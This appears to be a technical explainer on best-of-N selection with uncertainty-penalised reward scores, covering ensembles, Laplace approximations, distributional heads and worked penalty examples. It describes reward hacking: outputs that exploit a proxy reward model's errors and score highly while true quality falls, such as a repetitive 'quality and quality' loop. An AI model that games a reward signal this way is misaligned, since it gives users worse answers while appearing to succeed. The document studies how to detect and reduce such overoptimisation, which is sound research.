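# Uncertainty-penalised reward scores in best-of-N selection, and whether penalising entropy or variance helps

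## What is best-of-N selection, and why subtract uncertainty from the score?

Best-of-N selection is a way to get better answers from a language model without more training. The model writes N responses to the same prompt, a second model scores each one, and the user receives the response with the highest score. Some researchers call this reranking or rejection sampling. The method's weakness is the scoring model, which learned to imitate human judgement from a limited number of examples and scores some responses too highly. Choosing the highest score tends to select those responses. One proposed fix is to have the scoring model also output a measure of its uncertainty for each score, and to subtract a multiple of that measure from the score before choosing.

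### The procedure and the scorer

A run of best-of-N goes as follows.

1. The language model samples N responses to the prompt, each independently of the rest. These are the candidates.
2. A reward model takes the prompt and one candidate and returns a number. It does this for all N.
3. The candidate with the highest number becomes the answer. In symbols, the rule picks the i that maximises r(x, yᵢ), where x is the prompt and yᵢ the i-th candidate.

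With N = 1, best-of-N selection is ordinary sampling. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the method is simple, needs no extra training and works with almost any language model. However, it requires N generations for every answer.

If a single response to a maths problem has a 10% chance of being right, 30 independent responses will contain at least one right answer about 96% of the time. But best-of-N succeeds only when the highest-scoring correct response outscores every incorrect one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) starts from this condition and shows that, with an imperfect scorer, the success rate can approach 1 much more slowly as N grows than it would if any right answer were always selected, and that in some cases it falls towards zero.

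The scorer usually learns from comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to one prompt and marks the better one. To turn such marks into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. Training adjusts the reward model to maximise the average logarithm of this probability over the recorded preferences, where A is the response the annotator chose. The formula gives A a 50% chance of being preferred when the scores are equal, 73% when A scores 1 higher, and 95% when A scores 3 higher.

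The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two reward scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction and no best-of-N choice. The formula also allows for frequent disagreement among raters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a large reward model as a simulated annotator and drew 300,000 preference labels from the Bradley–Terry probabilities; 33.6% of the labels favoured the lower-scoring response. The trained scorer still returns only one number per response, with no indication of whether the training data held thousands of similar responses or none.

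### Overoptimisation

As N grows, the score of the chosen response rises on average, because adding candidates can't lower the maximum. True reward (the quality one cares about) often rises for a while too, then falls, a pattern called overoptimisation or reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid typically comes from a bidder who overestimated the item's value.

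The standard measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring the effect directly would take a great many human judgements, so they replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they named the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. On most of these labels they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Best-of-N then chose by the proxy's score, and the gold model graded the choice. Averaged over many prompts, gold reward first rose and then declined, and a simple curve fitted it:

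R = d(α − βd)

The variable d, defined below, measures the strength of selection and grows with N. The coefficient α is the initial gain per unit of d, and β determines how fast that gain shrinks as d grows, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to N = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at N up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data also helped, though with fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance.

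The smooth rise and fall describes the average, and results on a single prompt are messier. One of Gao and colleagues' test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At N = 10, the selected response was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At N = 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At N = 30,000, it was a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The gold model is only another reward model, and it scored the pothole above the correct answer, a sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want.

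Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the relation between score and quality breaks down. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy could not explain the fall, because it would make selection less effective but true reward would still rise with the proxy's score. Their explanation matters for uncertainty penalties because an uncertainty measure should, in principle, flag unfamiliar responses.

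The same pattern appears in newer experiments that check answers directly instead of scoring them with a gold model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) ran best-of-N with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on problems with checkable answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On the reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

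One could respond by collecting more preference data, but the gains come slowly. Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and N up to 8,192. The best gold reward attainable at any N grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Between M = 600 and M = 300,000, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted nearly as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact shape is uncertain, but under both curves each further gain requires multiplying the amount of data.

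Decline is not inevitable. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, true reward as a function of N has at most one turning point, which leaves four shapes: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise then a fall, or a fall then a rise. Yano and colleagues work out which shape to expect when the scores of correct and incorrect responses each follow a normal distribution. The rise and fall appears when correct answers score higher on average but incorrect answers have the more widely spread scores. For small N the averages decide; for large N the spread does, because the widest distribution supplies the most extreme values. The crossover comes at roughly

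N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation and the subscripts stand for correct and wrong. With a lead of 1 in the mean and standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.3, N* is about 260. Yano and colleagues offer this as a rough scale and not as the exact best N.

The spread in that formula measures how much scores vary across different wrong answers. A scorer could have such a spread even if its uncertainty about every response was low. Penalising uncertainty can therefore help only to the extent that the wrong answers with unusually high scores are also the ones whose scores are uncertain.

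### How strongly best-of-N selects

Papers in this field often plot reward against a KL divergence instead of against N. The KL divergence measures how far the distribution of selected responses has moved from the language model's own distribution: it is the average, over selected responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It is zero when the distributions coincide. The usual formula for best-of-N is

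KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

with natural logarithms. It gives 0 for N = 1, about 1.4 for N = 10, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10.0 for N = 60,000. The d in the curve of Gao and colleagues is the square root of this figure.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. As N grows, best-of-N soon returns the higher-scoring output nearly every time, and the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to exact when N draws are unlikely to contain the same response twice, which is usually true for long free-form answers but not for yes-or-no questions.

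The bound depends only on N and applies to any ranking score, including a penalised one. At a given N, a penalty therefore changes which responses the selection favours but not this nominal measure of its strength.

### The penalised score

The penalised score of a candidate is

S = μ − λU

where μ is the expected reward, U is a measure of the scorer's uncertainty about that reward, and λ, the penalty weight, sets how much expected reward to give up for one unit less of uncertainty. Best-of-N then picks the highest S in place of the highest μ. With λ = 0 the rule is plain best-of-N.

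Several quantities can serve as U. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, fit a reward model that outputs a normal distribution over each response's reward, and subtract a multiple of that distribution's standard deviation or variance. Yu and colleagues use the error of a second network, trained on typical responses to predict the reward model's internal features. If the scorer assigns probabilities to a few reward levels, U can be the Shannon entropy of those probabilities, H = −Σ p log p.

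Suppose one candidate has an expected reward of μ = 2.0 with uncertainty U = 0.9, and another has μ = 1.9 with U = 0.2. Plain best-of-N selects the first. With λ = 0.5, the penalised scores μ − λU are 1.55 and 1.80, so the penalised version selects the second. The user gives up 0.1 of expected reward for a much less uncertain estimate, which is a good trade if the first candidate's high score was an error caused by sparse training data.

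Yang and colleagues give an extreme example of what the penalty is meant to catch. Asked for an example of a company that gives back to its community, a model produced a response that degenerates into a loop about ensuring "quality and quality and quality". The proxy reward model scored it 7.1, and the gold model scored it −0.9. The response came from reinforcement learning against the proxy, not from best-of-N, but the fault in the scorer is the same. Few human-labelled comparisons can have contained text like this, so a scorer with a good estimate of its uncertainty would assign it a large U.

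The general principle is pessimism, which Yu and colleagues borrow from reinforcement learning. When an estimate is unreliable, a pessimistic method uses a deliberately low version of it, called a lower confidence bound. If U is small on ordinary responses and large on strange ones, S will seldom exceed the true reward by much, so a high S will usually indicate a high true reward.

Subtracting uncertainty can also penalise excellent responses, because an unusual proof or an original story may lie as far from the training data as a degenerate loop. For this reason, Yu and colleagues criticise as too conservative an earlier method which keeps the distribution of selected responses close to the language model's own. Their penalty is more selective because it acts on each response separately, but it can still penalise good responses wherever U reflects unfamiliarity rather than error.

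Evidence for a penalty therefore has to show that the penalty changes which response is chosen, and that the new response is better by true reward. If U is nearly the same for all N candidates, subtracting λU lowers every score by about the same amount and the winner stays the same. When the choice does change, the new response has to be checked against correct answers, human judgement or a gold model. Proxy reward can't be used to show an improvement, because the penalised choice can never have a higher μ than the plain choice.

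### Whose uncertainty?

The phrase "predictive entropy" can refer to two different distributions, and only one of them belongs in the penalised score.

The scorer's uncertainty is about the reward of a finished response. Suppose a scorer can assign only a high or a low rating. If it puts probability 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other, the entropy is 0.33 nats; at 0.5 each, it is 0.69. The generator's uncertainty is about the next token, the word or part of a word that the language model will write next. Its entropy is high when many continuations are plausible. If an answer could begin with any of a hundred good sentences, the generator's entropy is high, but the scorer may be confident about every resulting answer. The loop about quality is probably the opposite case, because the next token is easy to predict once a text has begun to repeat itself, while the scorer ought to be unsure about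 the reward of the whole text.

Generator entropy also appears in the theory of best-of-N, where it helps bound the error of the KL formula but doesn't indicate whether a response is good. Beirami and colleagues show that this error is at most 2N(N − 1)e^(−H₂), where H₂ is a variant of entropy (Rényi entropy of order 2) computed over the language model's whole responses. When H₂ is high, repeated responses are rare and the formula is accurate.

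Soft best-of-N involves another kind of entropy. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) analyses this method as a remedy for overoptimisation. The method picks one of the N candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(βr), so higher-scoring candidates are more likely to be chosen. Here β is a setting of the method, unrelated to the coefficient in Gao's curve, and a very large β gives ordinary best-of-N. These probabilities maximise expected reward plus 1/β times the entropy of the draw. This entropy is added to the reward, not subtracted, and it measures how evenly the probability is spread across the candidates. Two candidates with the same score have the same chance of being chosen, however unsure the scorer is about one of them.

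## Where does the uncertainty figure come from, and does it track the reward model's errors?

A standard reward model returns a single number, which doesn't include the uncertainty U needed for the penalised score. Developers can obtain U by training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree, by estimating how tightly the training data constrain one model's weights, or by training a model to predict a distribution of rewards. These methods measure different things, only some of which are related to whether a score is wrong.

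### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data. If a reward model is trained on only three comparisons involving legal advice, many settings of its weights fit them about equally well but score a new piece of legal advice differently. More comparisons would narrow the range of scores. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the reward itself. If half of all raters enjoy a sarcastic answer and the other half dislike it, more data won't remove the disagreement.

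Raters often disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined a dataset in which several people rated each response from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, 43% of responses received ratings at least 2 points apart, and 24% received both low and high ratings.

With several models that each predict a distribution, one can separate the two kinds. Suppose model k predicts a reward with mean μₖ and variance σₖ². If we pick a model at random and draw a reward from its distribution, then

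total variance = (average of σₖ²) + (variance of the μₖ)

The average of the variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the means is the epistemic part. Entropy splits in the same way. If pₖ is model k's distribution over a set of reward levels and p̄ is the average of these distributions, then

H(p̄) = (average of H(pₖ)) + I

Here I is the mutual information between the reward and the choice of model, which is the average drop in the reward's entropy from learning which model is right. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, gives both formulas.

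Suppose two models predict a reward that is either 0 or 1. If both give each value a probability of 0.5, the total variance is 0.25 and the total entropy is 0.69 nats, and both are entirely aleatoric. If one model instead gives a reward of 1 a probability of 0.95 and the other gives it 0.05, the average probability is still 0.5 and the totals are the same, but 0.20 of the variance and 0.49 nats of the entropy are now epistemic.

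A penalty on total uncertainty would treat these two cases alike. In the first case, the models all predict that raters are split, and an expected reward of 0.5 may be exactly right. In the second, at least one model is badly wrong. If the aim is to avoid reward-model error, the penalty should therefore target the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

Aleatoric uncertainty can be worth penalising too. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, argues that the developer of a chat model may want to avoid responses that some users find terrible, even if other users love them. But if true reward means the average human judgement, such a penalty changes the goal by giving up some true reward in exchange for consistency.

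The two kinds of uncertainty are also linked. The average of n noisy ratings has a standard error of σ/√n, so a model needs more data to learn the average rating where raters disagree more. Aleatoric spread can be a rough guide to error if the training data cover all responses about equally, but it's a poor one if some responses have thousands of close neighbours in the data and others have none.

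Which uncertainty counts as epistemic depends on the statistical model. *RewardUQ* assumes that each response has one fixed reward and that the only randomness is in the rater's choice between two responses, as in the plain Bradley–Terry model. Uncertainty about the reward is then entirely epistemic. Other methods treat the reward itself as random.

### Ensembles of reward models

The most common method trains an ensemble of K reward models and uses the standard deviation or variance of their K scores as U. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) built each model by copying a pre-trained language model, replacing its final layer with a randomly initialised one that outputs a reward, and fine-tuning the whole network on its own random half of the human comparisons. If each model returns a single score, their disagreement estimates only epistemic uncertainty.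 Some ensembles instead give each model a head that predicts a distribution, which lets them estimate both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, as *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) notes.

Ensembles need a lot of compute and storage. Best-of-N with 100 candidates and five reward models requires 500 scorings per prompt. The ten models in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) needed roughly 90 GB of storage, even though each was built on a language model of only 2 billion parameters. A lighter version in the same paper attaches ten reward heads to one shared network, which returns all ten scores in a single pass. Other methods keep the main network fixed and train several LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights), or switch off random parts of one network on each pass (Monte Carlo dropout).

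If the heads share a network whose features don't distinguish a correct proof from a plausible wrong one, every head will mis-score the wrong proof in much the same way, so their scores will differ little even though they are wrong.

Another problem is that Bradley–Terry training fixes a model's scores only up to an added constant. Suppose two models both score candidate A at 1, but score candidate B at 0 and 2 respectively. The standard deviation is 0 for A and 1.4 for B. If 5 is added to every score from the first model, A's scores become 6 and 1, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and B's become 5 and 2, with a standard deviation of 2.1. A now looks more uncertain than B, even though the models' scores for A differ only by the added constant. *RewardUQ* counters this with an extra training term that pulls scores towards zero, and describes it as a crucial step that developers often overlook.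 In best-of-N, subtracting each model's average score over the N candidates would also remove the offset.

### A distribution over one model's weights

A Laplace approximation needs only one trained model. After training, the developer measures the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply it rises as the weights move away from their final values. If the loss barely rises, many other values would fit the data about as well, so the weights are more uncertain. The method treats the weights as normally distributed around their trained values, with a covariance equal to the inverse of the curvature. This uncertainty in the weights makes the predicted reward uncertain too.

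The calculation is simplest when only the last layer is uncertain. The network turns a prompt and response into a vector z, and the reward is θᵀz for a weight vector θ. The mean and uncertainty are

μ = θᵀz and U = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

where H is the curvature matrix. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, H adds up (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ over all training pairs, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the vectors of the preferred and rejected responses, plus a small constant on the diagonal. Suppose z has just two entries, length and politeness, and the constant is 1. If 1,000 training pairs differ by one unit of length and 10 pairs differ by one unit of politeness, H has diagonal entries of 1,001 and 11. A response with one unit of length has U = 0.03, and a response with one unit of politeness has U = 0.30.

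This U depends on which responses the raters compared, but not on which they preferred. It can therefore flag unfamiliar text, but not a mistake that the raters made consistently, such as preferring longer answers.

Yang and colleagues apply the Laplace approximation to the weights of a LoRA adapter, so the uncertainty also reflects layers before the last one. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, derive nearly the same last-layer formula in a different way. They prove that b√(eᵀM⁻¹e), plus a constant, bounds the gap between estimated and true reward with high probability. Here e is the last-layer vector, M is the sum of eeᵀ over all training responses, and b depends on the data and the chosen probability. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, so for real models it motivates the formula more than it guarantees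 the bound. The formula adds little computation because the developer can invert M in advance. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, each response needs about 17 million extra multiplications, compared with the billions needed to run the reward model.

All of these estimates are epistemic. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) estimate the rewards together with how reliably each rater's choices follow them, then use confidence intervals in best-of-N selection. These intervals are also epistemic. The prediction error that Yu and colleagues subtract also measures unfamiliarity.

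### Heads that predict a distribution

The last layer of a reward model can also predict a distribution of rewards, usually with little extra computation. The spread of this distribution is mainly aleatoric. With a single model, the variance of the means and the mutual information are zero by definition, so all of the spread falls under the aleatoric term of the decomposition.

The reward model in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response's reward, which it treats as normally distributed. The probability that one response beats another is then the Bradley–Terry probability averaged over the possible rewards of both. When the means are 2 apart, this probability is 88% if the rewards are fixed and about 82% if each has σ = 1. A larger σ moves the prediction towards 50%, which lowers the training loss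 when the prediction is wrong and raises it when the prediction is right. Training therefore raises σ where the model often orders pairs wrongly and lowers it where the model is usually right.

Fixed rewards about 1.5 apart would also give 82%, so one comparison isn't enough to distinguish a wide spread from a small gap. The model has to learn the difference from patterns across many pairs. Training doesn't determine σ for text unlike any of those pairs, so the model may return a low σ for a score that is badly wrong.

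Sun and colleagues report that a higher σ does not always mean higher uncertainty, because its significance depends on the distance between means. They instead define U as the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of many other responses. For two distributions with σ = 1, the overlap is 1 if the means coincide and 0.32 if they are 3 apart. They designed this measure for training, and it would probably work poorly for best-of-N, because a candidate with a far higher mean than other responses overlaps with few of them. It therefore gets a low U, even if the high mean is the error that the penalty should catch.

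Dorka's model predicts a set of quantiles, such as the value that the reward falls below 90% of the time. To train that quantile, the loss penalises underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates. The quantile layers are added to a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and they need absolute ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, not just comparisons. Dorka states that the method models aleatoric uncertainty. A second network then takes a weighted average of the quantiles across attributes, which can hide conflicts between them. For example, if a response's predicted scores are 5 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, both with no spread, equal weights give a score of 3, also with no spread.

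*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) combines quantiles with conformal prediction, a method that adjusts intervals on held-out data until they contain the right value at a chosen rate. The usual conformal guarantee holds on average over data similar to the held-out set. The winner of a best-of-N selection is not a typical response, so intervals that contain the right value for 90% of responses may do so for far fewer winners.

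**Categories and rating tokens.** A categorical head assigns a probability to each of several reward levels. A language model acting as a judge can provide such probabilities without a new head. The developer asks it for a rating from 1 to 5, takes the next-token probabilities of the five digits, and rescales them to add up to 1. One forward pass gives both a mean and an entropy. These probabilities describe which digit the judge is likely to write, but they may not match how often human raters would choose each digit or how often the judge is wrong.

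A bounded scale also makes the uncertainty depend on the mean. On a scale from 1 to 5, a mean of 3 allows a variance of up to 4, but a mean of 4.8 allows at most 0.76. The highest-scoring candidates therefore tend to have low variance, even when the judge overrates them.

**Diffusion.** Wang and colleagues object that each of these heads restricts the distribution in advance, because a normal distribution has a single peak, categories are coarse, and predicted quantiles can cross, so that the 90% value falls below the 80% value. Their head starts from random noise and refines it into a reward in ten steps, guided by features from a frozen language model. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 rewards, whose standard deviation can serve as U. The language model runs only once per response, and only the small head is repeated. On one benchmark, accuracy rose from 56.5% with a single sample to 65.6%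 with 32.

The spread partly follows human disagreement. Wang and colleagues found that the sampled helpfulness scores formed separate clusters for 38% of responses on which raters differed by at most 1 point, and for 63% of those that received both low and high ratings. For helpfulness, the predicted distributions were also closer to the human ratings than a single distribution fitted to the whole dataset was. For correctness, they were closer on one distance measure and slightly further away on the other two. These results are evidence that the head captures some aleatoric uncertainty, but they don't show that the spread is larger where the mean is wrong.

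### The within-prompt condition

A penalty can change the choice only through differences in U among the candidates for one prompt. Let r*ᵢ be the true reward of candidate i, and let eᵢ = μᵢ − r*ᵢ be the amount by which the scorer overestimates it. The penalised score is then

Sᵢ = r*ᵢ + eᵢ − λUᵢ

The penalty λUᵢ helps if it cancels some of the differences in the scorer's errors eᵢ. This requires U to be higher for candidates the scorer overestimates than for the prompt's other candidates.

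Good calibration doesn't guarantee this, because calibration is an average over prompts. A scorer is calibrated if, for example, raters prefer the predicted response in 80% of the pairs to which it assigns an 80% probability. Suppose a scorer makes large errors on maths problems and gives every maths answer U = 0.9, but makes small errors on casual conversation and gives every reply there U = 0.1. U predicts the size of the errors very well across the whole dataset, but subtracting λU changes no best-of-N choice because all the candidates for a prompt receive the same penalty.

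The direction of the error matters too, but most tests measure only whether U is high where the error is large in either direction. A high U may also mark a good response that the scorer underrates, although the winner's curse makes such responses rarer near the top of the ranking.

Wang and colleagues tested both uses of uncertainty. They estimated the probability that the second-ranked candidate was better than the first, and discarded the 30% of prompts where the choice was most doubtful. On MATH, a set of competition problems, best-of-N accuracy on the remaining prompts rose from 50.8% to 57.0%, and the average gain over five tasks was 2.8 percentage points. Some of this gain would be possible without a predicted distribution, because a small gap between the top two candidates' mean scores is also a sign of a doubtful choice. When they answered every prompt and used the standard deviation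 to rerank candidates, no setting gained as much as 0.4 points.

### Measurements of uncertainty against error

Gleave and Irving ran an early direct test of whether ensemble disagreement tracks error. They trained reward models of 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters to compare summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. The predicted preference probabilities were well calibrated. But a model trained on 4,096 comparisons chosen because the ensemble disagreed on them most was no more accurate than one trained on a random selection.

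To find out why, they needed the true preference probabilities, so they trained one model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth. They drew new labels from those predictions to train fresh ensembles, then compared each ensemble's error on every pair with the variance among its members. The rank correlation was 0.25 with 3 members and only 0.36 with 42. At best, the variance explained about 13% of the variation in error.

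Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pre-trained model. Fine-tuning from a shared model keeps each member close to what that model already represents, which saves data but also means the members tend to make the same mistakes. They suggest pre-training several language models separately, which takes far more compute. Their study covers one task and small models, and it measures errors in the preference between two summaries, not overestimation of a single response.

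Later results are mixed. Zhang and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter gold model and trained a 7-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning against a proxy of the same size. They saved responses every ten training steps and correlated U with the gap between proxy and gold reward:

| Source of U | Anthropic HH (dialogue) | TL;DR (summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer formula, one 7B model | 0.984 | 0.994 |
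| Ensemble of three 7B models | 0.980 | 0.909 |
| Ensemble of three 3B models | 0.787 | −0.594 |

The correlations for the 7B models are far higher than those of Gleave and Irving, but they measure something different. During the training run, the responses drifted away from the reward model's data, and both U and the reward gap grew. This shared growth would produce a strong correlation even if U couldn't identify which of two responses from the same step is overrated. The result does show that U can detect a broad drift into unfamiliar text, but the negative correlation for the small ensemble on summaries suggests that even this can fail. Increasing that ensemble to five members didn't fix the problem.

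Sun and colleagues found a problem closer to the one that Gleave and Irving describe. They trained five reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found that the average disagreement was about the same on ordinary chat as on mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text. Their own overlap measure was lower on chat and higher on the unfamiliar datasets. However, they computed the overlap among responses within each dataset, so a dataset whose responses all have similar means looks uncertain even if σ hasn't changed. These results are also averages over whole datasets, so they don't test the ranking of candidates for a single prompt.

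### RewardUQ

Most studies adopt one way of estimating uncertainty and test it in one application. *RewardUQ* instead compares four methods under the same conditions:

- an ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen language model;
- an ensemble of 8 LoRA adapters, each with its own reward head;
- Monte Carlo dropout with 20 random masks, applied to a language model fine-tuned on preferences, whose change in the probability of a response serves as the reward;
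- a Bayesian linear head, which is the last-layer Laplace approximation described above.

The researchers trained these on three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of response pairs with known preferences. They started from general-purpose Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or from Skywork models of 0.6 to 8 billion, which are Qwen3 models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. They ran the adapter ensemble and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute required.

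Each method gives a response an interval from μ − βU to μ + βU, with β = 2 for the ensemble of heads and for dropout, and β = 0.5 for the Bayesian head. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses in a pair don't overlap. The main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones:

RS = CT / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + 0.2w)

Here w is the share of pairs that the model orders correctly, CT is the share of all pairs that it orders confidently and correctly, and CF is the share that it orders confidently but wrongly. With w = 0.8, CT = 0.40 and CF = 0.05, the score is 0.34. Two further measures assess calibration. One is the average gap between predicted and observed preference probabilities. The other is how far the observed frequencies fall outside the predicted bounds, which detects intervals that are too narrow but not those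 that are too wide.

The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on the smallest dataset. The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods that rely on a frozen network did much better when they started from Skywork models. When they started from general-purpose models, they did worse than the adapter ensemble and dropout, which can adapt the network's features during training. Larger models scored better, but the gains shrank as size increased, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Calibration was similar across methods, with an average error usually below 0.10, although the bounds from the ensemble of heads became much worse at 32 billion parameters.

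The results suggest that starting from a model that has already learned to predict preferences can improve a penalty with little extra compute. The compute needed for a full ensemble is also harder to justify, since a single linear head often did as well or better.

*RewardUQ* leaves out reinforcement learning tests to isolate the quality of the uncertainty estimates, and it includes no best-of-N experiment. Its main score also can't show that the within-prompt condition holds, even though RewardBench compares responses to the same prompt. If U were identical for every response, a pair would count as confident whenever its two reward scores differed by more than 2βU. Since pairs with larger gaps are more often ranked correctly, the method could still score well, but a penalty based on the same U would never change which candidate is selected.

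## How does the penalty change which response is chosen?

Subtracting λU puts a price on uncertainty. Suppose candidate A has both a higher mean and a higher uncertainty than candidate B. A stays ahead as long as μA − λUA is larger than μB − λUB. Solving for λ gives the crossover weight:

λ* = (μA − μB) / (UA − UB)

A has the higher penalised score when the weight is below λ*, and B does when the weight is above it. In the earlier example, with means of 2.0 and 1.9 and uncertainties of 0.9 and 0.2, λ* is 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14, so a weight of 0.5 was more than enough to change the choice. If A has the higher mean and an equal or lower uncertainty, no positive weight can put B ahead.

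### Shared uncertainty

Uncertainty that all the candidates for a prompt share cancels in UA − UB, so it doesn't affect the crossover weight.

A shared amount of uncertainty cancels exactly only if it is added to U itself. Suppose the 0.9 and 0.2 above are standard deviations that reflect the scorer's limited data, and that independent disagreement among raters adds a variance of 1 to each response. The total variances are then 1.81 and 1.04, which still differ by 0.77. But the standard deviations become 1.35 and 1.02, which differ by only 0.33 instead of 0.7, so the crossover weight for a standard-deviation penalty rises from 0.14 to 0.31. Shared rater disagreement therefore weakens a penalty on the total standard deviation, even though it does not indicate which candidate is better.

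### More than two candidates

Investors face the same trade-off between expected return and risk. *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (Johnstone and Lindley, 2013) reviews the theory that Markowitz developed in the 1950s. An investor first discards any portfolio if another has a higher mean return and a lower standard deviation. The remaining portfolios form the "efficient frontier", and the investor chooses among them based on their attitude to risk.

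In best-of-N, λ sets how heavily uncertainty counts against a candidate. At λ = 0, the candidate with the highest mean wins. As λ rises, each new winner has a lower mean and a lower uncertainty than the one before, until the least uncertain candidate wins regardless of its mean. Some candidates never win at any λ, even though no other candidate has both a higher mean and a lower uncertainty. If A has a higher mean and uncertainty than B, and B has a higher mean and uncertainty than C, then B wins at some λ only if it overtakes A at a lower λ than the one at which C overtakes B.

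If the candidates' means follow a standard normal distribution, the gap between the highest and second-highest averages 0.54 when N = 10 and 0.36 when N = 100. A smaller gap means a smaller crossover weight, so the same λ tends to change more choices as N grows.

### Three responses on a five-point scale

The choice of uncertainty measure U can matter as much as the penalty weight. In this invented example, a scorer predicts the probability of each rating from 1 to 5 for each of three responses to the same prompt.

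| Response | Predicted ratings | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 with probability 0.8, 1 with 0.2 | 4.20 | 2.56 | 1.60 | 0.500 |
| B | 3 with 0.25, 4 with 0.5, 5 with 0.25 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.040 |
| C | 4 with 0.95, 3 with 0.05 | 3.95 | 0.0475 | 0.22 | 0.199 |

Plain best-of-N selects A. With a variance penalty of weight λ, A still scores highest when λ is below about 0.097 (0.20/2.06), B scores highest between that and about 0.11 (0.05/0.4525), and C scores highest above that.

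With an entropy penalty, best-of-N chooses A until λ reaches 0.25/0.302, about 0.83, and C from there on. It would never choose B, even if C weren't available, because B has a lower mean and a higher entropy than A.

With a standard-deviation penalty, the choice also switches directly from A to C, at a weight of about 0.18, but for a different reason. B scores higher than A only at weights above 0.22, where C is already ahead of both.

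### Why entropy and variance disagree

Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on the ratings attached to them. *An Entropy-based Coefficient of Determination with Adjustment of Optimization Bias* (2026) interprets e^H as the number of equally likely outcomes that would produce the same entropy. By this count, A is as uncertain as a choice among 1.6 ratings, B among 2.8, and C among 1.2. B has the highest entropy because it uses three ratings, even though they are neighbours. A uses only two, and it makes no difference that they are the best and worst possible ratings.

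If A's 20% chance of a 1 became a 20% chance of a 4, its entropy would still be 0.500, but its variance would fall from 2.56 to 0.16. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (Haas and Hüllermeier, 2025) argues that this makes entropy a poor measure for ordered categories such as credit ratings or stages of a disease. The two measures also peak at different distributions. On a five-point scale, entropy is highest when all five ratings are equally likely (1.61 nats, with a variance of 2), while variance is highest when the rating is equally likely to be 1 or 5 (a variance of 4, with an entropy of 0.69 nats).

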